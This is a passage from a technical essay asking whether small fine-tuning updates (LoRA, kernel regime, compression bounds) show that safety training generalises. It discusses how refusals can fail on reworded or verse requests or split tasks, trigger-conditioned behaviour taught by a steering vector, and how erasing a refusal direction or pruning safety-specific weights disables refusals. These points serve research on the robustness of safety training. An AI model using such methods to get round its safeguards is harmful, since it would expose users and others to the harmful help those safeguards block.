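Their theorem gives a reason to expect this. It applies to tasks that an infinitely wide pre-trained model would solve without fine-tuning, so that $\chi$ approaches zero as the width grows. In their worked example, a small linear network, the first-order effect of a step is proportional to $\chi$ and the leading correction to $\chi^2$. Halving $\chi$ therefore halves the size of the correction relative to the first-order effect. During pre-training $\chi$ is not small, so both terms matter, and the network learns new features.

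This makes the wording of the task important. Standard fine-tuning of a classifier adds a new output layer that was not pre-trained. Prompt-based fine-tuning instead has the model fill in a blank, as it did in pre-training. To classify a film review, one adds "It was" and a blank, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". On SST-2, a collection of film reviews, with 16 examples per class, prompt-based fine-tuning reached 89.0% accuracy and kernel regression 88.3%. With a new output layer, the figures were 79.7% and 62.3%. With a blank but no added words, fine-tuning still reached 88.1%, but kernel regression fell to 78.3%.

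The assumption about width has weaker support. Malladi and colleagues compared the average size of $\chi$ in two RoBERTa models with widths of 768 and 1,024. It was lower in the wider model on four tasks, the same on two and higher on three. The wider model is also deeper, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of width.

Adam needs a kernel of its own. Early in training its steps depend mainly on the sign of each entry in the gradient, so the change in the output on $x'$ after a step on $x$ is proportional to

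$$\nabla f(x';\theta_0)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\big).$$

In the two-weight example, a step on the English request now moves both weights equally. The kernel values become 7 for the English request, 3 for the French one and 1 for the programming question, so the step now raises the refusal score on the programming question too. This kernel is also not symmetric. Training the model to refuse the programming question would move the weights along (1, −1) and lower the English refusal score. The effect of a training step on other inputs therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on the model and the data.

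The sign-based formula describes only the early part of training. Malladi and colleagues cite a proof by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large, including late in training.

### Fourteen tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested how often real fine-tuning meets the two conditions by tuning RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks. They used 16 or 64 examples per class and repeated each run with five random samples. By their criteria, kernel regression consistently solved 12 of the tasks, and fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on 8 of those.

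The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the tasks, with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent. The last column is the share of fine-tuning's gain that kernel regression also achieves.

| Task | Before tuning | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 79.0 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 95% |
| MR (film reviews) | 71.9 | 85.6 | 86.4 | 106% |
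| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 53.1 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 85% |
| TREC (type of question) | 27.4 | 93.2 | 77.8 | 77% |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 51.2 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 75% |
| MNLI (implication, three answers) | 48.1 | 68.7 | 60.4 | 60% |
| SNLI (implication, three answers) | 49.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 | 57% |

Kernel regression shows how well a model can perform using the fixed features, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning used them. To test that, Malladi and colleagues put the fine-tuned weights into the linear formula and measured the resulting model's performance. It kept 93% of the gain from fine-tuning on SST-2, after training with Adam, and 26% on SNLI. On MNLI with 16 examples per class, it scored 43.6%, below the 48.1% the model scored before fine-tuning.

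The two tests can disagree. Kernel regression solved AG News, a task of sorting news by topic, but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave linearly on it, probably because the best-performing learning rate was too large. A smaller one could also have solved the task, so whether a model stays in the kernel regime depends partly on the learning rate the developer chooses.

The count of eight depends on lenient thresholds, which the researchers set by hand, and they advise readers to check the underlying results. Kernel regression "solves" a task if it reaches 90% of fine-tuning's score. As with intrinsic dimension, what the model could do before fine-tuning counts towards this threshold. On CR, a set of product reviews, fine-tuning reached 94.3%, so the cutoff is 84.9%, and the untuned model already scored 86.2%. Linearisation counts as holding if the linear formula achieves at least half of the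 improvement from fine-tuning.

The features count as fixed if the kernel's entries change by less than 200% on average. On the four sentiment tasks, with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent, the average change was between 37% and 97%. The features were therefore fixed only in a loose sense, even where the linear formula predicted accuracy well.

Malladi and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor prompts. The prompt for TREC was little more than a colon, and the one for MNLI and SNLI put the word "Maybe" between two sentences, which often made the result ungrammatical. But prompts don't explain everything, and the researchers call what remains a deeper mystery. The theory predicts linear behaviour where the pre-trained model is already fairly good at a task. Yet the kernel fell short on MNLI and SNLI, where the model did much better than chance before tuning, and did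 well on RTE, where the model was near chance.

The effect of more data varied by task. Between 64 and 512 examples per class, the kernel's shortfall grew from 3.6 to 8.5 points on the paraphrase task MRPC and from 8.3 to 11.0 on MNLI, but shrank from 11.8 to 9.3 on SNLI. With two classes, 512 examples per class makes 1,024 in total, about the size of the developer's set of refusals. But choosing between two labels is far simpler than writing a refusal, and the experiments covered only one model, which fills in blanks and does not write text.

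### Why restricted updates can work equally well

The kernel can also explain why random slices and LoRA work. Training in a random slice of $k$ dimensions replaces each gradient with a random projection onto $k$ numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such projections approximately preserve dot products. The kernel consists of dot products, so it hardly changes, and neither does the result of training.

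Malladi and colleagues make this precise. For $N$ training examples, the probability that any kernel value changes by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the largest possible one is at most

$$4N^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\epsilon^2-\epsilon^3)\,k}{4}\right).$$

The number of dimensions needed does not depend on the number of weights. For 1,000 examples, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, about 8,100 dimensions are enough whether the model has a million weights or a trillion. This helps explain why intrinsic dimensions can be so low, but the measured values are lower still. RoBERTa-Large needed only 207 dimensions for the paraphrase task, with far more than 1,000 examples. Evidently the kernel does not have to stay intact for the model to reach 90% of the score.

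The argument for LoRA is similar. At the start of training $B$ is zero, so changing $A$ has no effect on the output and only $B$ learns. If $u_i$ is the input to a weight matrix on example $i$ and $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output, then full fine-tuning and LoRA have the kernels

$$K(i,j) = (g_i\cdot g_j)(u_i\cdot u_j), \qquad K_{\text{LoRA}}(i,j) = (g_i\cdot g_j)(Au_i\cdot Au_j).$$

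The random matrix $A$ projects the inputs onto $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the rank. By the same calculation, the guarantee would need a rank of about 8,100, which is more than a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have. In practice, however, LoRA did well at rank 8. On SST-2 with 64 examples per class, it reached 90.0%, compared with 89.7% for full fine-tuning and 89.2% for kernel regression with either kernel.

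Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, let both matrices learn and get a much lower requirement. They assume that the model stays linear in its weights and has $K$ outputs for each of $N$ examples. Full fine-tuning then always has a best solution whose rank $r$ satisfies

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} \le KN.$$

The proof works by counting dimensions. The training loss depends on the update only through the $KN$ changes it makes to the outputs. If the rank is high enough, there are more than $KN$ independent ways to adjust the solution, so at least one adjustment leaves every output unchanged. Moving far enough along that adjustment lowers the rank by at least one without increasing the loss. Repeating this brings the rank down to the limit.

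A good low-rank solution could still be hard to find. LoRA multiplies two trained matrices, so even when the model is linear in the full weights, the loss can have bad local minima, which are points that are not the best solution but that no small change improves. Jang and colleagues prove that in this linear case, the loss almost never has a bad local minimum when $r(r+1)/2$ exceeds $KN$. The theorem requires adding a tiny random term to the loss, which LoRA users do not do.

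For 1,000 examples with a single output each, a solution of rank 44 exists and LoRA of rank 45 can find it. This applies to a classifier trained to label requests as harmful or harmless. The theorem requires a much higher rank for a model trained to write refusals, because each token is then a separate example and each word-piece in the vocabulary a separate output. With 1,000 refusals of 50 tokens each and a vocabulary of 100,000, $KN$ is 5 billion and the required rank is about 100,000. The theorem therefore does not explain why rank-1 adapters can train a model that writes text.

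Jang and colleagues also bound how much worse the trained model does on new examples than the best possible linear one. At 95% confidence, the bound is roughly

$$\frac{30\,\sqrt{K}\,R\,\lVert\delta^*\rVert_*}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $R$ limits the size of the gradients, and $\lVert\delta^*\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values of the best update $\delta^*$. Here the size of an update really does enter a generalisation guarantee: if the pre-trained model is already close to the best solution, fewer examples are enough. The guarantee still covers only new examples from the same source.

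In their experiments, LoRA at several ranks reached the same training loss as full fine-tuning on language, image and speech tasks with 32 to 64 examples. Lower ranks took longer, which the theorem does not cover. They ran these tests on linearised models, so the results confirm the mathematics but give no evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is linear. They rely on Malladi and colleagues for that evidence.

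### Making fine-tuning linear with a penalty

A developer who wants linear behaviour can try to enforce it. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the loss that grows with the distance from the pre-trained weights:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Without the penalty, their limit on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to the training time $t$. With a constant penalty it levels off, and the distance can never exceed

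$$\frac{2L\,e_0}{\lambda},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the outputs change with the weights and $e_0$ is the error before fine-tuning.

The difference between the outputs of the tuned model and those of the linear one is at most

$$b\left(t - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right), \qquad b = 2L^2 e_0\left(\frac{4L' e_0}{\lambda} + 1\right),$$

where $L'$ limits how fast the gradients change. A stronger penalty makes $b$ smaller, but only down to a point, and the bound keeps growing with training time however strong the penalty is. One reason is that the proof compares the penalised model with a linear model trained without a penalty. A very strong penalty holds the tuned model near its starting point while the linear one goes on learning, so the two must differ.

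Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with rank-8 LoRA. These are their results for SST-2:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance from the starting weights | Difference from the linear model's outputs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

The strongest penalties brought the model closer to linear and made it somewhat less accurate. But between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, the distance the model moved fell by almost four fifths while its difference from the linear model grew. On CoLA, a test of whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, the difference mostly shrank as the penalty increased. So a model that has moved less is not necessarily more linear, because curvature along the direction of movement matters as well as distance.

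Despite the paper's title, the linearity analysis applies only to fine-tuning with this penalty, as the researchers acknowledge in the appendix. They think ordinary fine-tuning may sometimes also tend to stay close to the start, but they do not prove it. Because they impose the regime through the penalty, their results cannot show that the developer's unpenalised training on 1,000 refusals stays inside it. The theory also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, while the experiments use cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models) and a variant of Adam.

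They also propose a way to predict how well LoRA will do before training it. The condition number of the kernel,

$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max} + \sigma}{\lambda_{\min} + \sigma},$$

compares its largest eigenvalue with its smallest. A low value means that the model learns all patterns at similar speeds. Computing it from 32 examples took about four minutes for a large set of Yelp reviews, against nearly 13 hours of fine-tuning. With LoRA on one type of attention matrix in three layers, the condition numbers put four data sets in the right order:

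| Data set | Condition number | Accuracy after LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 9.6 | 89.5 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 39 | 88.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 451 | 83.6 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2,320 | 73.3 |

Four data sets of different difficulty are weak evidence, and the condition number is much less informative within a single data set. On IMDb, changing which matrices were trained moved the condition number from 9.6 to 5,899, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues respond that comparisons are fair only when the type and number of trained parameters are the same. In OPT-125M, a small text-generating model, Yelp had a higher condition number than IMDb and also much higher accuracy, 82.1% against 70.0%.

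The theory doesn't predict the correlation either. It puts the training error between two limits:

$$\left(\frac{\sigma\lVert y\rVert}{\sigma+\lambda_{\max}}\right)^2 \le \text{training error} \le \left(\frac{\sigma\lVert y\rVert}{\sigma+\lambda_{\min}}\right)^2.$$

The researchers found that $\lambda_{\min}$ was almost always close to zero, so the upper limit is about the error a model would get by always answering zero. The condition number then mostly reflects $\lambda_{\max}$, and a larger $\lambda_{\max}$ only lowers the lower limit. If anything, that would suggest that a high condition number permits a smaller error. The correlation observed on these tasks may be real, but it does not follow from linearity. The bound also covers only the training examples.

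### Following the kernel as it changes

The "kernel view" can refer to either of two claims. The global claim is that the kernel stays close to its value at the pre-trained weights throughout fine-tuning. The local claim is only that the kernel at the current weights describes each small step.

The model $f = ab$ shows the difference between the local and global claims. Suppose training raises both weights from 1 to 2 in 100 equal steps, so $f$ rises by 3. The local claim holds here, because recomputing the gradient at each step and adding up the first-order changes gives 2.99. The global claim fails, because using the starting gradient throughout gives 2, which is a third too low.

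Evidence of feature learning in a fine-tuning run refutes the global claim for that run. If the kernel has changed substantially, kernel regression at the pre-trained weights no longer describes what the model learned, and guarantees that assume a fixed kernel do not apply. The failures on SNLI and MNLI are evidence of feature learning. The local claim still holds, because it follows from calculus for any smooth model with small enough steps. Confirming it for a particular model therefore does not support the global claim.

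Ren and Sutherland built an account of fine-tuning on the local claim in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025). They track how one step on a training prompt $x$ with response $y$ changes the log-probabilities $\log \pi_t$ of possible responses to another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi_t(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A_t(x')\, K_t(x',x)\, G_t(x,y).$$

Here $G_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw scores for each possible output, $K_t$ is the tangent kernel for those scores at step $t$, and $A_t$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. All three can change from step to step, so the formula does not require a constant kernel. It also separates the training method from the model, since supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation have different $G_t$, while $K_t$ depends on the model's current weights and the two inputs.

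Ren and Sutherland observed that the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response can fall during preference tuning. They trace this to training that pushes down a response the model was already unlikely to give. Most of the probability removed from that response goes to whichever response is already the likeliest, which they call the squeezing effect.

A small calculation shows how it works. Suppose a model can answer a harmful request in four ways, and treat each answer as a single outcome whose score training can adjust directly. One step with a learning rate of 1 pushes down only the rejected answer:

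| Answer | Probability before (%) | Change in score | Probability after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual harmful answer | 70 | +0.70 | 80.3 |
| Another harmful answer | 20 | +0.20 | 13.9 |
| Refusal | 9 | +0.09 | 5.6 |
| Rejected harmful answer | 1 | −0.99 | 0.2 |

The step almost eliminates the rejected answer, as the developer intended, but it also makes the model more likely to give its usual harmful answer and less likely to refuse. Real preference tuning also raises the probability of the chosen refusal, which can outweigh this effect. The effect is weaker if the model often gives the rejected answer. Consistent with this, Ren and Sutherland found that it helps to include the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning first, which makes them more likely by the time preference tuning begins.

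Researchers have also used gradient similarity to study harmful fine-tuning (see "Which behaviour a small update teaches"). But a local formula predicts only the next step. To forecast the result of a whole run, one must either do the run to get the kernel at every later step or have a reason to think that the kernel will not change much. Even slight curvature can add up over a long run and make the model drift in directions that the initial kernel does not predict (see "Whether safety training survives later fine-tuning").

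## The argument from small updates to safe behaviour

A developer who finds that refusals carry over to fresh test requests may be tempted to treat the smallness of the update as a reason to trust the model in use. Written out, the argument is:

1. Safety training makes only a small update to the model, in free parameters, rank, bits or distance.
2. A small update has a small gap between performance on the training examples and performance on new ones.
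3. If the gap is small, the safety behaviour will hold in the situations that matter.

Therefore, safety training generalises to those situations.

### Four meanings of "small"

The argument only works if "small" means the same thing in the first two premises. Each theory supports them in its own sense:

| Sense of "small" | Evidence that updates can be small | Link to a small gap |
|---|---|---|
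| Few free parameters (intrinsic dimension) | 207 for RoBERTa-Large on paraphrases | Requires training inside the slice, with limited precision |
| Low rank | Rank-1 adapters match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning | Theorems that need hundreds of examples per trained parameter |
| Few bits (description length) | Under 8,000 bits for a model with 4 billion weights | The compression bound, for any training method |
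| Short distance (kernel regime) | Shared patterns need little movement of the weights | Bounds that grow with distance |

*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), a case study on textures, derives a gap of order $R/\sqrt{M}$, where $R$ is the maximum distance the weights can move and $M$ is the number of examples. Halving $R$ improves this guarantee as much as quadrupling $M$. The result assumes that small changes to the weights barely change the network's outputs, and it does not concern language models.

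Evidence that an update is small in one sense often doesn't show that it is small in the sense a theorem requires. For example, a rank-1 adapter has the lowest possible rank but usually has far too many parameters for a useful compression bound.

For one safety task, a fine-tuning update can be described in few enough bits to give a useful generalisation guarantee. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned guardrail models, which label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. Their most compact update trains one number per layer and rounds each to one of three values. For a guardrail model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, this takes 64 bits, plus 16 for a shared scale. Ordinary LoRA adapters gave no useful guarantee for any of the five models on any of the four data sets.

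These are the results for compact updates to a model with 1 billion weights, where the last column is the highest error rate that the bound allows:

| Data set | Training examples | Error on test examples | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% |

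The difference between the last two columns shrinks from 19 points to about 1 as the amount of data grows. But even the best guarantee is only that the model mislabels fewer than 23% of responses, because it actually mislabels about 21%.

A small gap is therefore not enough, because the argument also requires good training performance. Suppose the developer's model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in its training set. Suppose also that safety training usually makes a small update, though this has to be measured (see "Whether safety behaviour is low-dimensional"). Even then, the step from a small gap to safe behaviour needs a justification.

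### When the inputs come from another source

The bounds assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. For a guardrail model, the source includes the chat model whose responses it checks, that model's system prompt and sampling settings, and the mix of user prompts. If any of these changes, Lamb and colleagues have to recalculate the guarantee on newly labelled examples. The source can include attacks. Egida, for example, consists entirely of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around safety training). But a guarantee calculated on Egida covers only attacks from that same collection, not a new technique.

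There is a theorem for inputs from a different source in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu, Alur and Kang. It requires $m'$ prompts from the new source, with $n'$ scored answers to each. The expected reward on that source is then at least the measured reward minus

$$\Delta\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}},$$

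where $\Delta$ is the range of the reward and $\delta$ the probability that the guarantee fails. The description length $C(h)$, which dominated the original bound, is gone, because the model is finished before anyone draws the new prompts.

With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the penalty is 2.4 points at 95% confidence. It is the same for a student whose update takes 7,726 bits as for a model in which training changed billions of weights, because the guarantee comes entirely from testing on the new source.

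*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that specifying a probability distribution does not show that future conversations will follow it. This holds even if the source is defined broadly enough to include everything users will ever type. What a user types next can depend on the model's last response, the interface and the user's task. Users whose harmful requests are refused often deliberately reword them and try again, so refusals push the inputs away from the training source.

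### One failure in a million requests

Even when the source stays the same, the bounds concern average performance. In the earlier example, a 5,000-bit update trained on 456,285 prompts had a penalty of 7 points. If that model had refused every harmful request in training, the bound would still allow 70,000 failures per million new requests.

A sharper calculation is possible when there are no failures at all. A model that fails on a share $p$ of requests gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

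$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model handles 1,000 fresh requests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

A perfect result on the training examples is weaker evidence. The compression bound allots an update of $C$ bits only the share $0.05 \times 2^{-C}$ of the allowed failure probability, and using that share in place of 0.05 gives

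$$p \le \frac{C\ln 2 + 3}{n}.$$

| Examples without a failure | Limit on the failure rate with 1,000 examples | Examples needed for a limit of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh test of a finished model | 0.3% | 3 million |
| Training set, 80-bit update | 5.8% | 58 million |
| Training set, 5,000-bit update | None | 3.5 billion |

Shortening the update brings the guarantee closer to that of a fresh test of the same size, but can never improve on it.

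*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that fails on one request in a million has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million requests.

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures from a small test by estimating, for each query, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. A query that has drawn only refusals may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer. They turn these probabilities into scores, fit a curve to the ten highest, and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is much more informative about rare failures than an average,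 but it uses the model's output probabilities, not the size of its update. It also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose that none of the developer's 1,000 training requests is in verse, and neither is any request in the test set. Two rules then fit all the data:

- Refuse harmful requests.
- Refuse harmful requests unless they are in verse.

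A model following either rule has a gap of zero. Every theorem about the gap therefore holds for both models, even though one of them will explain how to build a weapon if the request is written in rhyme.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for systems that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. In its example, a medical system chooses between two treatments whose effects are related to the patient's blood pressure. Two possible internal models make the same predictions about everything observable in training, but different predictions about patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at the better level. The table shows the average outcome each model predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

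| Situation | Internal model | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Either | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed | First | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed | Second | 0.8 | 0.4 |

However long observers watch the system in training, they can't tell which treatment it will choose for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when training behaviour rules out a choice. In this example, it could do so only if more than half of the training patients had the better blood pressure, and only two fifths did. Observers can therefore predict the system's choice in some new situations, but mainly in those that resemble common ones.

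The theories of small updates differ in what they imply about the two refusal rules. Intrinsic dimension cannot distinguish them, because the score that determines $d_{90}$ includes no requests in verse, so a random slice counts as a success whichever rule it contains.

Low rank doesn't guarantee that refusal generalises either. A rank-1 adapter responds to a single feature of the input, $a^\top x$. Suppose the model represents harmfulness and verse as two coordinates, each 0 or 1. With $a = (1, 0)$, the adapter pushes towards refusal on all harmful requests, whereas with $a = (1, -1)$ it pushes towards refusal on harmful prose but has no effect on harmful verse. Both updates have rank 1 and the same number of parameters.

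Description length gives the plain rule an advantage, but perhaps only a slight one. If the pre-trained model already recognises verse, the update only has to select that feature, which takes about 10 bits if there are 1,000 to choose from. For an 80-bit update and 1,000 examples without a failure, the extra bits raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 5.8% to 6.5%. Neither limit covers requests in verse. The advantage can also reverse, because description length counts only changes from the original model. If that model tends to answer anything phrased as a poem, an update that leaves this tendency in place may be shorter than one that removes it.

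A very small update can teach a model a conditional rule, including one that makes an exception to its usual behaviour. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, which has 12 billion weights, to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. A steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, was enough. They added it at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, and the model made the right choice on nearly all new examples from the same source. They suggest that the vector makes the last token pick up information from the trigger when there is one. The training data demonstrated this exception, so the experiment doesn't show that training will add an exception by itself.

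According to the tangent kernel, how much a harmful request in verse gains from training on prose depends on its kernel value with the training requests. If that value were 0.2, as it was between the French request and each of the 1,000 English ones in the earlier example, the verse request would gain just as little as the French one did. If it were 0.8, the verse request would gain 0.89, nearly as much as the training requests themselves. The update is the same size in both cases, because verse played no part in training. The difference comes from how the pre-trained model represents verse, so it cannot be predicted from the size of the update.

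### The reply from natural concepts

A defender of the argument can reply that the two rules are not equally likely in practice. The pre-training text is full of distinctions between harmful and harmless acts but rarely involves the category "harmful and not in verse". An update too small to build a new concept has to rely on concepts already in the model, which may be largely the ones people use. Lamb and colleagues similarly say that their short updates are enough because the guardrail models already contain the relevant knowledge.

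Some of Wang and colleagues' experiments support this reply. They trained Gemma to choose consistently between a risky and a safe option in invented scenarios, without labelling either option. Afterwards the model could identify its own tendency as risky or safe, although the training examples had not asked it to. A LoRA adapter on a single layer had learned to push the activations along almost the same line at every token they checked, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The words most closely associated with the direction for safe choices included "cautious" and "lowering".

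In another task, the model was trained on inputs and outputs of a hidden function and then asked to describe the function. For the function $3x + 2$, an adapter on one early layer succeeded, while adapters on all layers almost completely failed. The smaller update generalised further, as we would expect if the reply is right. However, the directions learned in tasks other than the one about risk had no obvious meaning, and the trigger experiment shows that a single vector can encode a narrow rule as well as a broad concept.

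The reply also needs an account of which concepts are natural. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, begin from the observation that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have done most of the work of finding possible meanings before hearing the word. They then consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

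- **Mediation:** once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ give no further information about each other.
- **Redundancy:** $X_1$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$.

The temperature of a gas is an example, because it can be measured from any sizeable part of the gas and distant parts have nothing else in common. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent's variable is natural, it can be calculated from whatever variable the other agent uses to explain the same observations. No other kind of variable has this guarantee, and the guarantee holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

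Natural variables do not always exist, and harmfulness may not be one. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two steps of a task that a user gives the model. If the user divides a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, neither step alone reveals the harm, so redundancy fails. Safety training is most likely to be tested in cases like this. Even if harmfulness is natural, the theorem shows only that the model's concepts contain the information needed to recover ours. It does not show that training on 1,000 refusals ties refusal to that concept rather than to a similar one.

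To support the reply, experiments would have to show that, with the same training data, models given smaller updates behave better on inputs from new sources. David and colleagues have some evidence for this. On 72 test prompts unrelated to the training task, their compressed adapter, trained on mismatched reasoning, stayed closer to the original model than an adapter trained on correct reasoning. They caution that this does not establish a general link between shorter updates and better behaviour on inputs from other sources. A model can also stay close to the original and be unsafe. If the original model helps with harmful requests written in verse, and the update has little effect on how it responds to verse, the updated model will still help with them.

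The other evidence needed is successful prediction from the pre-trained model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) comes close to this. It studies emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning (see "Which behaviour a small update teaches"). The model's activations on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The researchers also varied the learning schedule on one data set, looking for a model that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. This suggests that training may consistently favour one of the rules that fit the data, as the reply requires, although here the favoured rule was harmful.

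The developer of the refusing model could test this directly. Before fine-tuning, they would compute the kernel values between the 1,000 training requests and harmful requests in verse, in French or spread over several steps, and use them to predict the refusal rate for each group. They would then train the model several times on the same requests, with updates of different sizes, to see whether the predictions hold and whether update size affects refusal rates in ways the kernel values don't predict.

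## Whether safety behaviour is low-dimensional

The premise that safety training makes only a small update could mean that a small update is enough to produce the behaviour, or that ordinary safety training makes a small one. There is good evidence that small updates are enough to make a model refuse harmful requests, but few researchers have measured how large an update ordinary safety training makes.

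### A direction for refusal

A model's activations at any one token are a list of thousands of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found a single direction in each that controlled refusal. Erasing it from the activations stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on other abilities. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

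This result is about activations, but it suggests why a low-rank update might be enough. If a rank-1 adapter's output direction $b$ is the refusal direction and its input feature $a^\top x$ picks out harmful requests, the adapter makes the model refuse those requests. This works only if the model already represents harmfulness along some direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction in chat models, separate from the refusal direction. Some jailbreaks stopped the model from refusing while it still represented the request as harmful.

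Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone here is the set of all non-negative combinations of several perpendicular directions, and each of these combinations controls refusal.

The usual way of estimating a direction is to subtract the average activations on one set of examples from the average on another. This always gives a single direction, so it cannot show whether safety behaviour depends on several. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $r$ independent directions distinguish the two sets, this estimate misses $r-1$ dimensions however many examples one collects.

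In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. These ranged from declining to help with a crime to declining a question too vague to answer. In the Gemma model, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

Even that similarity may come partly from the method, because most of the directions were calculated by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts. If three averages lie equally far from a common centre in perpendicular directions, subtracting one from each of the other two gives two directions with a cosine of exactly 0.5.

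Despite these differences, adding any of the directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it worded the refusal. Erasing the safety direction was more selective. It removed most refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were impossible or incomplete, or that treated the model as a person.

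Refusal of harmful requests therefore depends on at most a few directions. We can't infer from this how much the model had to change during training to produce refusal, because intervening on a single direction can switch off a behaviour that relies on much else in the model.

### Weights that matter only for safety

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to locate safety behaviour in the weights of two Llama 2 chat models. They scored parts of each weight matrix for their importance to refusing harmful requests and to following ordinary instructions, then isolated the parts that mattered only for refusals. These were about 3% of the individual weights or, in a separate analysis by direction, about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse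 from zero to over 90%, while its average accuracy on six general tasks fell only slightly.

These small fractions still cover many weights and ranks. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is about 200 million, and 2.5% of the ranks in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is about 100.

The fractions also leave out everything that refusals share with other abilities. Wei and colleagues point out that a model that declines to list the steps of a fraud must first understand the request and recognise that fraud is illegal. They excluded weights important to general ability, so the 3% is the part used for safety alone. They also studied only the finished chat models, so their figures don't show how far safety training had moved the weights.

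### Superficial alignment

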